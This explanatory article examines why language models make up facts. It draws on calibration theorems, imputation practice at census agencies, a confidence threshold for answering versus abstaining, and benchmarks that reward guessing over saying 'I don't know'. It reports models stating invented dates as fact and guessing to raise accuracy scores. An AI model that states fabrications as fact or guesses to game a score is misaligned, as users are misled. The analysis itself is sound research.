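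The models did worst when the only clue to a source's completeness was its type. Across the models and four main prompts, they were right on 82 to 100 percent of these sources when they were complete, but on at most 28 percent when they were incomplete. The researchers decided which sources counted as complete, so some of the errors may reflect real ambiguity. But a similar weakness appeared with real conference proceedings. Given the rule and asked to reason, Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 98 percent of the time when the list covered only one of two collections in full, but 28 percent of the time when it was a partial list of titles from both.

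These models were fairly small, and stronger ones may do better. An earlier test, *AbsenceBench* (2025), found that models were poor at the even simpler task of identifying what had been removed from a document when the prompt contained both the original and the shortened version.

In both tests, the prompt gave the models something to check. When a model recalls no report of a conviction, it has to judge how complete its training text is, which the user's question doesn't describe. It also has to allow for its own failures of recall, because it finds nothing both when no conviction was reported and when it can't retrieve the report.

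## Why a calibrated model still makes things up

Suppose a model drew the right conclusions from what its training text omits, so that its probabilities for a missing fact were exactly those the evidence supports. It could still give a false date almost every time someone asked for a birthday that no document records. The word "calibrated" can obscure this problem because researchers use it for two different properties of a model.

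### Two meanings of calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when she predicts a 30 percent chance of rain. A language model can be calibrated in the probabilities it generates text from or in the ones it attaches to its answers.

Generative calibration concerns the probabilities with which a model generates text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) defines it over pieces of information instead of words, because one fact can be worded in many ways. A model is calibrated if the claims it generates with any given probability, such as one in a thousand, have that same average frequency in the kind of text it learned from.

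A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of 100 answers given with 70 percent confidence, about 70 should be right.

Suppose a model has never seen a certain woman's birthday and gives each of 365 dates the same probability. Accurate text about her would always give her real birthday and never the other 364 dates, so the average frequency across all the dates is 1/365. This matches the probability the model gives each date, so its generative calibration is perfect. But when it states a date picked at random, it is wrong 364 times in 365.

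The table compares this model with three others, assuming that the training text always answers such questions with a date and that an unhedged statement counts as a claim of full confidence.

| Response to a question about an unlisted birthday | Generative calibration | Calibrated confidence | Responses with a false date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random date, stated flatly | Yes | No | 99.7% |
| A random date, with "I am 0.3 percent sure" | Yes | Yes | 99.7% |
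| Always 1 January, with "I am 0.3 percent sure" | No | Yes | 99.7% |
| Always "I don't know" | No | Does not apply | 0% |

Neither property prevents false dates, and the only model that avoids them lacks generative calibration.

### From generating statements to judging them

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues extend this argument to language models in general. They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that the training text contains no errors. They imagine a yes-or-no test called Is-It-Valid, in which half the items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can be used as a classifier on this test. A text is classified as valid if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise.

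Theorem 1 links the model's mistakes on the test to the errors it generates:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model misclassifies.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones.
- δ measures miscalibration, and has nothing to do with the δ of sensitivity analysis. It is the difference between two shares: how much of the model's own output lies above the threshold, and how much of the training distribution does.

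The proof treats accepted errors and rejected valid texts separately. If the model accepts an error, it generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, while the test includes it with a probability of only 1/(2|E|). Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The model rejects a valid text if it gives that text a probability of at most 1/|E|, so rejected valid texts can make up at most |V|/|E| of its output. In a calibrated model, all the texts at or below this threshold make up the same share of the output as of the training distribution, so errors must fill the rest of that share.

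The model with 365 equally likely dates shows how tight the inequality can be. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies them all as errors. This is correct for every error on the test but wrong for every valid item, so err_iiv is one half. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, which is less than a thousandth of a percentage point below the true rate.

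A pretrained model should have a small δ because pretraining minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to text x. If the model gave too much total probability to the texts above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down slightly would reduce the loss, so training would not yet have reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss under this scaling. Calibration in this sense requires no knowledge, since a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of zero.

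Theorem 1 covers errors unrelated to missing facts. A trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two, cannot reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of", because the pronoun that settles it came earlier in the sentence, outside the two words the model uses. If both versions are equally common, the model gets at least half of them wrong. Predicting errors caused by missing facts also requires estimating how much the training text left out.

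### Facts that appear exactly once

That estimate comes from Alan Turing's method for missing mass, which I. J. Good published in 1953. Missing mass is the probability that the next item from a source will be one not yet in the sample.

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, in which 40 celebrities appear 20 times each and another 200 people appear once. To estimate how often a new statement would be about someone not yet in the collection, she can remove each statement in turn and check whether any of the other 999 mention the same person. For 200 statements, none do, so the estimate, called the singleton rate, is 200/1,000, or 20 percent. The rate is a share of statements, not of people, 83 percent of whom appear only once.

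Theorem 3 uses the singleton rate, sr, to bound the error rate on arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern a model could learn. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. The correction terms lower that figure, and in small collections they remove it altogether. The table shows the bound for a singleton rate of 20 percent and a δ of zero.

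| Training examples about birthdays | Lowest error rate the theorem allows | Highest error rate of the best-case model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | No limit | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The last column comes from a calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues construct in the paper's supplement. It memorises every answer in the training data and spreads its guesses evenly over the possible answers to each question it has not seen. Because this model exists, nobody can prove a much higher minimum for calibrated models in general.

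This model makes errors only about people who are absent from the training data. It correctly gives the birthdays that appear once, and those matter only because their number indicates how many others are missing from the data. If users asked only about people absent from the data, 99.7 percent of the dates the model gave would be wrong, whatever the singleton rate.

Training cannot have depended on birthdays that were absent from the data, so the proof can treat those dates as if they were drawn at random after training. No model can expect to do better than a coin toss on them in the Is-It-Valid test, which means a misclassification rate of one half. Theorem 1 doubles that rate to one, and the missing mass determines how often questions about such dates come up.

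Kalai and Vempala proved the original version of this result in 2023, for models that generate text without being given a question and cannot abstain. They illustrate it with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, because the person typing knows what she ate and can reject the suggestion. A model that writes the whole sentence by itself has almost certainly invented the lunch. If half of all such sentences appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model should fabricate about half of those it writes.

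Few references to books and articles appear only once in the training text, because authors list their publications on web pages and CVs and other people cite them. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may lack the capacity to store so many titles. If so, the cause is closer to the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues measured than to a gap in the training text. Looking titles up in a database would then help even if the database contained nothing the model hadn't been trained on.

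### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 3 assumes that the correct answer to each question is chosen uniformly at random and independently of every other answer. Birthdays come close to this. But a model can usually infer a person's native language from the country where she grew up, and it can learn the rules of arithmetic to work out sums, so the theorem sets no minimum rate of made-up answers for questions about native languages or sums.

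The missing answers in this setting are also ignorable in Rubin's sense, so the theorem shows that fabrication arises even under the most favourable missingness mechanism. When the mechanism is non-ignorable, a model can match its training text perfectly and still have the wrong distribution, as it would if it learned about drug trials only from published ones.

Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training data contain no falsehoods, that each fact has only one possible wording, and that users ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training data. They expect more errors when these conditions fail, so the minimum is probably too low. Kalai and Vempala say that some complications could reduce errors instead, such as documents that contain several facts each. Neither paper estimates the singleton rate of a real training corpus, so the theorems do not predict the error rate of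 any particular model.

### How abstaining escapes the bound

The theorems apply to models fresh from pretraining, which are trained to reproduce the distribution of their training text. Developers can train a model further so that it abstains more often than the people who wrote that text. Suppose a model answers every birthday question that its training data covered and replies "I don't know" to the rest. It makes no errors, but it abstains on questions that people in the training distribution would have answered. If the missing mass is 20 percent, these abstentions raise δ to 20 percent. Subtracting that from a singleton rate of about 20 percent leaves a minimum error rate of zero, so the model does not contradict the theorem.

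Adding examples of abstention to the training text would not stop a calibrated model from making things up. If people who are asked for somebody's birthday say they don't know 30 percent of the time, a calibrated model that lacks the date will also say so 30 percent of the time and make up a date the other 70 percent. It imitates how often people say "I don't know", but it should say so whenever it lacks the answer itself.

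Kalai and colleagues conclude that an aligned model, one trained to behave as its users need, should not hallucinate and so should be poorly calibrated. This applies only to generative calibration. An aligned model can still judge accurately how likely its answers are to be right, and some training methods encourage this by rewarding accurate stated confidence. In an earlier version of the paper, Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a program that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

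They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. These results support the argument less than they may seem to, because on a multiple-choice question the probability the model gives to option B is also its confidence in B, so the two kinds of calibration are the same. The change after reinforcement learning may therefore be partly a loss of useful information about which answers to trust.

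Poor calibration does not reduce errors by itself, as the model that always answers "1 January" shows. *Innovation* (2026) identifies a more direct cause of errors, the probability a model gives to statements absent from its training text. If false statements vastly outnumber true ones and nothing in the training text distinguishes them, nearly all of the new statements a model generates will be false. The paper proves that the hallucination rate is then comparable to the rate of new statements for any language model, even when the training text is very large. A model can avoid these errors by generating only statements found in its training text, but then it never generalises to facts of this kind.

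### Tests with small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship with data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained them on 10,000 entries from a film database. Each entry listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Such a model can easily attach the wrong director to a real film. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent.

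The slope is half what it would be if the error rate equalled the singleton rate. This is compatible with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because the models with more once-seen facts were also less calibrated. Miao and Kearns found that the numbers varied a lot with the type of model and data, so they use the inequality as a qualitative guide.

They then trained four older transformer models on invented biographies and deliberately miscalibrated some of the models by repeating part of the training data. In T5-Small, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40 percent, while the singleton rate stayed the same. But in two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by only 8 to 10 percent.

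These rates describe biographies that the models wrote freely. After the repetition, T5-Small gave more probability to facts it had learned well, so it generated uncertain ones less often. When the researchers asked for a particular person's details, its error rate stayed roughly where it was before the repetition, whereas ordinary training kept lowering it. Repetition can thus lead a model to write about people whose details it has learned well, but it doesn't help a user who asks about a person it has learned little about. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may mention the repeated facts too often.

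The experiments support the predicted trade-off between calibration and hallucination, but only for small models and simple, structured facts. They do not show how large the effect is in a current chatbot, which has had much more post-training.

### An average that matches no case

Some methods that minimise error produce values that could not be true, whereas a date drawn at random could be. For example, if half the staff at a firm work 20 hours a week and half work 40, an analyst who wants the smallest expected squared error should fill in one person's missing hours as 30, although nobody at the firm works 30 hours. A random draw from the staff's hours has a larger expected squared error, but it is always a number of hours that somebody works.

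*Are Hallucinations Bad Estimations?* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as an output that is improbable under every hidden state that could have produced the data. The analyst's 30 hours fits this definition because it is improbable under both part-time and full-time work. The paper proves that for infinitely many distributions, the estimate with the lowest possible expected loss is a hallucination in this sense. More data or a larger model would not help, because the estimate is already optimal.

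The result fits mean imputation better than it fits language models. The main proof assumes squared error, whereas language models minimise cross-entropy. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues extend the proof to cross-entropy, but there they average lists of probabilities instead of answers. For the firm, the best forecast gives each contract a probability of 50 percent, which describes neither group of workers. A model that samples from this forecast will still answer 20 or 40. Similarly, a model that splits its probability between 1 March and 1 November names one of those dates rather than a date in early July.

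Their experiment with language models adds little. They trained two small Qwen models further on 300 open-ended questions with two answers each, then compared the models' answers with common wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions. For the larger model, similarity rose from 0.187 to between 0.210 and 0.217. But the measure counts matching stretches of characters, so a change in the style or length of the answers could have caused the increase.

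### One draw and how the model reports it

Drawing from the right distribution avoids impossible values like the analyst's 30 hours, but it does not prevent fabrication. Proper imputation makes several draws and counts the differences between them towards the margin of error. When a chatbot draws a date at random, it states that date as fact and does not mention that 364 others were just as likely. The distribution and the draw can be the same in both cases, so the fault lies in how the model reports the draw.

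A model that knows nothing about a woman's birthday can still answer truthfully by saying "I have no record of her birthday, and any date is about equally likely." If it instead says "Her birthday is 3 July", it is almost certainly wrong.

Attaching a calibrated confidence to the date would also make the report accurate, though perhaps not useful, since a date with a 0.3 percent chance of being right doesn't help someone plan a birthday party. Kalai and colleagues discuss this in connection with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions whose creators also publish each model's calibration error. A model that got every question wrong and claimed 0 percent confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero, while one that was always right and claimed 0 percent would have the worst possible calibration error. They argue that in many applications a model should withhold an answer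 when its confidence is so low, especially from users who ignore warnings.

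## When to fill a gap and when to flag it

Statisticians who use multiple imputation fill every gap, however little they know about the missing value. The filled values only serve a later analysis, so a poor guess at one person's height does little harm. Rubin's conditions rule out treating a filled value as an observed one, so they explain why stating an invented birthday as fact is wrong. They don't determine whether a model should offer a guess, add a warning or say nothing. Statistical offices face a similar choice when they publish data, and decision theory supplies a rule for making it.

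### How statistical offices mark filled values

IPUMS, a project at the University of Minnesota, distributes individual records from US censuses. IPUMS's *Introduction to data editing and allocation* describes the flags that accompany them, which are code numbers stored separately from the values. The 1950 census uses these:

| Flag | Where the value came from |
|---|---|
| 0 | The original record, unaltered |
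| 1 to 3 | A logical edit, such as "never married" for a child under 12 |
| 4 to 6 | A "hot deck", which copies the value from a similar person's record |
| 7 to 8 | A "cold deck", which draws from a fixed distribution or uses the most common value |

Within each group, the exact number shows what was wrong with the original entry, such as being illegible or missing. IPUMS describes logical edits as usually quite reliable, so a researcher might accept those and examine the others more closely. A language model can also deduce a value from the prompt, imitate similar cases or fall back on the most common answer, but its sentence may look the same whichever method it used.

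IPUMS generally recommends that researchers keep values flagged as imputed. Its *Occupation (Census) Allocation Flag* shows that 262,253 of about 2.8 million records from the 2000 census, or 9.3 percent, have an imputed occupation. Dropping such values assumes that the people with missing answers resemble the whole population, while copying answers from similar people assumes only that they resemble others with the same key characteristics.

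Flags should also carry over into later calculations. The Census Bureau's *2018 SIPP*, documentation for a US income survey, provides code that marks a person's earnings from a job as imputed if any variable used to calculate them is imputed. A model that guesses the date of a contract and calculates a deadline from it should likewise flag both dates.

Statistical offices also mark empty cells. SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025), an international standard, has separate codes for data that exist but that nobody collected, data that an office has suppressed, and data that cannot exist. The last code would suit the year Hungary won the World Cup, since Hungary has never won. *Handling missing observed values*, from the UK's Office for National Statistics, describes software that accepts a blank only if another column explains why the value is missing. An explanation is just as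 useful when a model abstains. A user who reads "The contract you uploaded has no date" can look for another copy, while one who reads "Hungary has never won" knows that there is no year to find.

SDMX lets users assume that a value with no code is normal, which usually means the agency has enough confidence in it. People read unmarked sentences in much the same way. The 2025 version of the list also added a code for values whose status is unavailable. Strictly speaking, that code would fit much of a model's output, because a model has no record of which facts it has.

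Some offices publish only the share of values they filled in. According to the Census Bureau's *Item Allocation Rates Definitions*, the bureau reports these rates alongside its estimates so that users can judge how complete the data are. A rate for a whole table can't show which entries to doubt. Similarly, a general notice that a chatbot makes mistakes can't show which of its statements to doubt.

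### Five possible responses

Suppose a user asks when a company's lease began, and the documents in the prompt don't give the date. The model has at least five options, most of which have a counterpart in official statistics.

| Response | Example | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly | The lease began on 1 March 2019. | An unflagged value |
| Answer with a mark | Probably 1 March 2019, judging by the first rent payment. | A value flagged as estimated |
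| Give candidates or a range | 1 March (60 percent) or 1 April 2019 (30 percent). | An interval |
| Ask | Do you have a signed copy of the lease? | Contacting the respondent again |
| Abstain | The documents don't give the start date. | A blank with a reason |

Statistical offices try asking the respondent again before they fill a gap. Statistics Canada's *Imputation* places imputation after follow-up with respondents, where follow-up is possible. Follow-up costs money, and offices sometimes cut back on it. In late 2012 the Census Bureau stopped following up incomplete mail forms for its largest household survey, which caused most of the rise in missing answers the next year. A model can ask much more easily because the user is already in the conversation, and a model with a search tool can also look the fact up.

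### The threshold rule

To choose between answering and abstaining, suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer costs L and abstaining scores zero. If the model's best answer is right with probability p, answering earns an average of

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero when p × (1 + L) is greater than L. The model should therefore answer when

p > L / (1 + L)

If a model assigns probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent to three possible answers, its best guess has p = 0.6. The table shows what that guess earns at different values of L.

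| Cost of an error (L) | Probability needed to answer | Average score for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | Above 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | Above 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −3.0 |
| 99 | Above 99% | −39.0 |

The model should guess if the penalty for an error equals the reward for a correct answer, but not if the penalty is three times the reward. Kalai and colleagues cite C. K. Chow for the classic approach of penalising errors. Chow's 1970 paper examined the trade-off between a recognition system's errors and the inputs it rejects. Engineers call the choice to abstain the "reject option".

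The rule uses only the probability that the best answer is right, so response entropy cannot replace that probability. Two answers at 60 and 40 percent have lower entropy than the three answers above, but the rule gives the same decision in both cases. The probability must also be accurate. On the questions in Van Buuren's experiment that depended most on the missing paragraph, gpt-4o-mini's sampling-based confidence was 52 percent but its accuracy was 5 percent. With L = 1, answering would gain an average of 0.04 per question if the 52 percent were accurate, but at 5 percent accuracy it loses an average of 0.90.

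A warning can make it worthwhile to give an answer that would otherwise be too risky. Suppose L is 3 and the warning leads the user to check the answer. A correct answer then scores 0.8, because checking takes time, and a wrong one scores −0.5. The 60 percent guess scores 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.28 with the warning, compared with −0.6 without it. With these numbers, the model should abstain below about 38 percent, answer with a warning between 38 and 93 percent, and answer plainly above that. If the user ignores warnings, an answer with a warning scores no better than a plain one, and the threshold returns to 75 percent.

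Asking the user is often even better. If the user has the fact and we subtract 0.1 for the time and annoyance of the question, asking scores 0.9. With L = 3, a plain answer scores higher only if the model assigns it a probability above 97.5 percent. A list of the two most likely answers includes the right one 90 percent of the time, which helps a user who can check both against a record, but not one who must act on a single value immediately.

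### Filling a gap without knowing the purpose

The threshold depends on L, and L depends on what the user will do with the answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up elevator capacity limit. The direction of an error can matter too, since overstating the capacity is more dangerous than understating it. But users rarely say how sure they need a model to be.

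Statisticians have a similar problem. Rubin developed multiple imputation for agencies that fill gaps in data for analysts they may never meet. In 1994 Xiao-Li Meng introduced the term congeniality for the fit between the agency's imputation model and the analyst's method. Roughly, an imputation model is congenial to an analysis if a single Bayesian model could produce both the filled values and the analyst's results.

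Suppose graduates in a survey earn $10,000 a year more than other people, and half of the incomes are missing for reasons unrelated to income or education. An agency fills them in with the incomes of people of the same age and sex, but ignores education. If education is unrelated to age and sex, the filled-in incomes show no gap between graduates and others, so a researcher who compares the two finds a difference of only about $5,000. Another researcher who wants the average income of the whole survey gets the right answer from the same file.

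Similarly, the Census Bureau filled in missing incomes in the 1990 census by copying them from people matched partly by age, but its oldest age group was 65 and over. IPUMS warns that the filled-in incomes for people over 80 are likely to be too high, because many were copied from younger people, who were more likely to be earning. The method could still work well for estimating average income among everyone over 65.

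Manski describes medical researchers who lacked some of their patients' genetic markers and filled in the missing ones using only the markers they had. The filled-in markers add no information about how the patients fared, so in large samples they cannot improve on predictions from the known markers alone.

Even the analyst's choice of average can cause a mismatch with the imputer. *Dissecting Multiple Imputation from a Multi-Phase Inference Perspective* (Xie and Meng, 2017) describes an imputer who assumes a normal distribution. The imputations are congenial to an analyst who estimates the distribution's centre with the mean, but not to one who uses the median to guard against outliers.

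As a general precaution, an imputer can follow Murray's advice to use as much of the relevant information as possible, and an analyst can widen the margin of error. Xie and Meng propose doing this by adding the within- and between-imputation standard errors, instead of adding their squares as Rubin's formula does. In the earlier example with five completed datasets, this raises the standard error from 2.65 to 3.65. The wider margin covers any mismatch between imputer and analyst, provided the imputer's model is approximately valid.

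A language model is in the imputer's position when it doesn't know why somebody wants a fact. It can take similar precautions by using every clue to the purpose in the conversation and being more cautious when there are few. It can also explain how it arrived at a value, so the user can judge whether the method suits the task.

### Four requests

A lawyer asks a model to draft a legal brief but doesn't say when the parties signed the contract. The lawyer can find the date, and a wrong one could mislead a court. If L is 99, the model would have to be 99 percent sure of the date, which it cannot be without a document that states it. It should finish the brief, leave a visible gap such as "[date of signing]" and ask for the date. Inserting a plausible date and flagging it only in the chat would be riskier, because the warning would not be in the brief when the lawyer files it. Any deadline that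 depends on the date should also stay blank.

Code often needs values that nobody specified. A programmer might ask for a script that retries failed downloads without saying how many times. There is no true number, so setting it to three is a design choice, not a factual claim. The programmer can easily change it, especially if the model makes it a named setting at the top of the script. Asking would probably take more time than it saved. But if the programmer hasn't said whether the script may overwrite existing files, the model should ask, because a wrong choice could destroy data. And if the script relies on a software library's default timeout, that default is a matter of fact, and the model can confabulate it.

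A novelist who asks for a new character's birthday is asking for an invented date. The answer isn't presented as fact, so it isn't a confabulation and needs no warning. The date only has to fit the rest of the story. If the character turns thirty at a Christmas party, her birthday can't be 3 July. A question about a character in a published novel is different, because the book may give a date.

Suppose a doctor dictates a medical note and the recording is inaudible where she gives the dose. If 95 percent of patients on the drug take 10 mg and L is again 99, entering 10 mg would score 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4 on average, so the model should write "dose inaudible" and ask the doctor. Entering the usual dose without a mark would be single imputation, and the next clinician would probably read it as what the doctor said. The reason for the gap also matters. Noise on the recording is unrelated to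 the dose, but if the doctor simply didn't mention it, the usual dose may be more likely, because people tend to leave out what is normal. Even a probability of 98 percent, though, would be below the 99 percent threshold.

### Combining stakes, spread and mechanism

Statistical offices have combined some of these considerations in fixed rules. Statistics Canada's *Quality indicator interpretation*, an archived table, grades estimates by their relative standard error and the share of imputed data. An estimate with a standard error below 5 percent of its value gets an A if less than 10 percent of the data are imputed, but a C if the share is between 33 and 60 percent. If the share is above 60 percent, the estimate gets an F, meaning it is too unreliable to publish.

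In its 2016 census, Statistics Canada suppressed results for areas where non-response exceeded 50 percent. Its *2021 Census Data Quality Guidelines* (2022) report that it has dropped this practice and now advises users to treat results from such areas with caution. According to the guidelines, a high imputation rate does not necessarily mean poor quality if the agency filled the gaps using closely related information. Publishing results with a warning lets users with different stakes decide for themselves whether to rely on them, provided they read the warning.

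The next table applies this approach to language models. It is a synthesis of the arguments above and not a published standard.

| Cost of an error | Spread of the model's answers | What is known about the gap | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | The user wants something invented | Fill it, consistently with the context |
| Low | Narrow | Known cases are a fair guide | Answer plainly |
| Low | Wide | Known cases are a fair guide | Give a marked guess or a few candidates |
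| High | Narrow | Known cases are a fair guide | Check or ask; otherwise answer only above the threshold |
| High | Wide | Known cases are a fair guide | Ask; otherwise leave a visible gap and explain it |
| Low or high | Any | Known cases are misleading | Correct for the bias or abstain |
| Low or high | Any | The fact may not exist | Question the premise |

A private citizen's criminal record belongs in the row for misleading cases. Close agreement among samples isn't reassuring there, because they may all share the same bias. Samples can agree on a wrong answer even where known cases are a fair guide, so high-stakes answers need an outside check.

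The parts of AI companies' published standards that Kalai and colleagues discuss are less specific on this point. They summarise OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, as ranking a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. They call this ranking vague. Any penalty L above zero for a wrong answer satisfies it, so a model that answers whenever it is at least 10 percent sure (L = 1/9) and one that answers only when it is at least 99 percent sure (L = 99) could both comply.

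Kalai and colleagues cite a "net score" from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing. It gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, which implies a confidence threshold of 50 percent. This is a way of scoring tests, not an instruction for conversations. Kalai and colleagues consider it arguably better than no penalty for errors, but not appropriate everywhere. For the dose in the medical note, 50 percent would be far too low.

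### When every answer carries a warning

Too much caution can make a model useless. If a model answers only when it is at least 90 percent sure, then on questions it has an 80 percent chance of getting right, it withholds four correct answers for every error it prevents. That is too cautious when errors do little harm. Constant warnings are also a problem, because readers learn to skip them, including the few that matter.

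One argument for warning selectively is that it shows users which answers to check. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong. If it puts a warning on all of them, the user can't tell which to check. If it marks only 15, including 8 of the wrong ones, more than half of the marked answers are wrong, compared with about 2 percent of the rest. A user who checks those 15 catches most of the errors. The census flags are useful for the same reason, since about 91 percent of the occupations in the 2000 records have no flag.

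A specific warning is also more useful than a general one. "I estimated this date from the first rent payment" gives the user something to check, whereas "this may be inaccurate" could apply to any sentence.

Flagging only a model's doubtful answers requires a way to identify them, and methods such as semantic entropy do this imperfectly. When a model's good answers can't be distinguished from its bad ones, extra warnings add little, and looking the fact up or asking the user is more likely to prevent an error.

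## How scoring treats guesses and abstentions

Most benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing when unsure never lowers a model's score.

### Why a guess never scores less

Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never maximizes the expected score under a binary grader, which gives every response either 1 or 0 and every abstention 0. Such a grader accepts at least one answer, and the number of plausible answers is finite. However unsure the model is about which answer the grader accepts, at least one must have some chance of being right, so giving that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. Even a badly chosen guess cannot score below 0. On 3,650 questions about unlisted birthdays, a model that guesses would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, while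 a model that abstains would score 0 and make no errors.

Results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, show the effect on real models. When Kalai and colleagues ran it on two small OpenAI models, o4-mini answered 20.6 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-5-mini 16.0 percent. But o4-mini got 76.8 percent wrong, compared with 20.8 percent for GPT-5-mini, which declined to answer most of the rest. A penalty of 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. Accuracy was not meant to be SimpleQA's main score, but developers often report it as such.

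Kalai and colleagues also surveyed ten influential benchmarks, which cover science, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, in which a second language model rates responses to real user requests from 1 to 10. That model is instructed to give a 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and a 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" may therefore score below an answer that is partly made up.

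Some tests reward abstention. One test of social bias includes many questions that the supplied text doesn't answer, and its answer key lists "I don't know" as the correct response to them. But Kalai and colleagues argue that a few such tests have little influence while the best-known ones reward guessing, so they want to change how the main benchmarks are scored.

Their survey shows that the incentive to guess exists but doesn't measure how strongly it affects models. Developers choose data and training methods partly by benchmark scores, so the incentive probably has some effect. But that effect cannot be decisive, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its abstentions lowered its accuracy.

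### Stating the penalty in the question

Even when a test penalises errors, a language model usually isn't told the scoring rule, so it can't adjust to it. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which include the rule in the question. For example, the rule might be that a wrong answer loses 3 points, or that abstaining earns 75 percent of the credit for a correct answer.

Deducting L points for an error is equivalent to awarding t = L/(1 + L) points for an abstention. Under the second rule, a correct answer, an abstention and an error score 1, t and 0. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L, which are the scores under the first rule. With L = 3, the scores 1, 0.75 and 0 become 1, 0 and −3. Under both rules, answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the probability of being correct is above 75 percent. Kalai and colleagues mostly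 used the version with a reward for abstaining because they found it easier to understand.

An open rubric can also set the penalty to zero and include an instruction to make a best guess. When Kalai and colleagues did this, GPT-5-mini's abstention rate fell from 63.2 to 1.5 percent and its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2 percent. This means o4-mini's lead under ordinary scoring came from more frequent guessing rather than greater knowledge.

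### An experiment with two samples

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a simple check against hallucination. The model answers each question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. The system gives the first answer if they are and abstains otherwise.

The test covered all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of late 2025. Each table cell gives the average score without the check, then with it.

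| Model | No rule stated, L = 0 | No rule stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

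Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check lowered every model's score, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it raised every score. The first two columns show that, out of 100 questions, the check reduced Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers from 71 to 61 and its wrong answers from 28 to 9. For Gemini, the check is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is more than about half a point.

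The check improved scores at L = 1 even when the prompt did not mention the penalty, so penalising errors is enough to make the check useful. Stating the penalty also led the models to adjust without the check, raising GPT-5's score at L = 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

When the stated penalty was zero, the prompt told the model never to abstain, so the system chose the better of the two answers instead of withholding both. The small gains in the zero-penalty column therefore don't show that abstaining doesn't lower the score when only accuracy counts.

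The check is multiple imputation with two draws, the fewest that can reveal disagreement. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60 percent of samples and gives two different wrong answers in 30 and 10 percent. Two samples agree 46 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), and the agreed answer is right in 78 percent of those cases. If a wrong answer loses one point (L = 1), a single sample scores 0.20 on average and the check scores 0.26. If a wrong answer loses nothing (L = 0), the check lowers the average score from 0.60 to 0.36.

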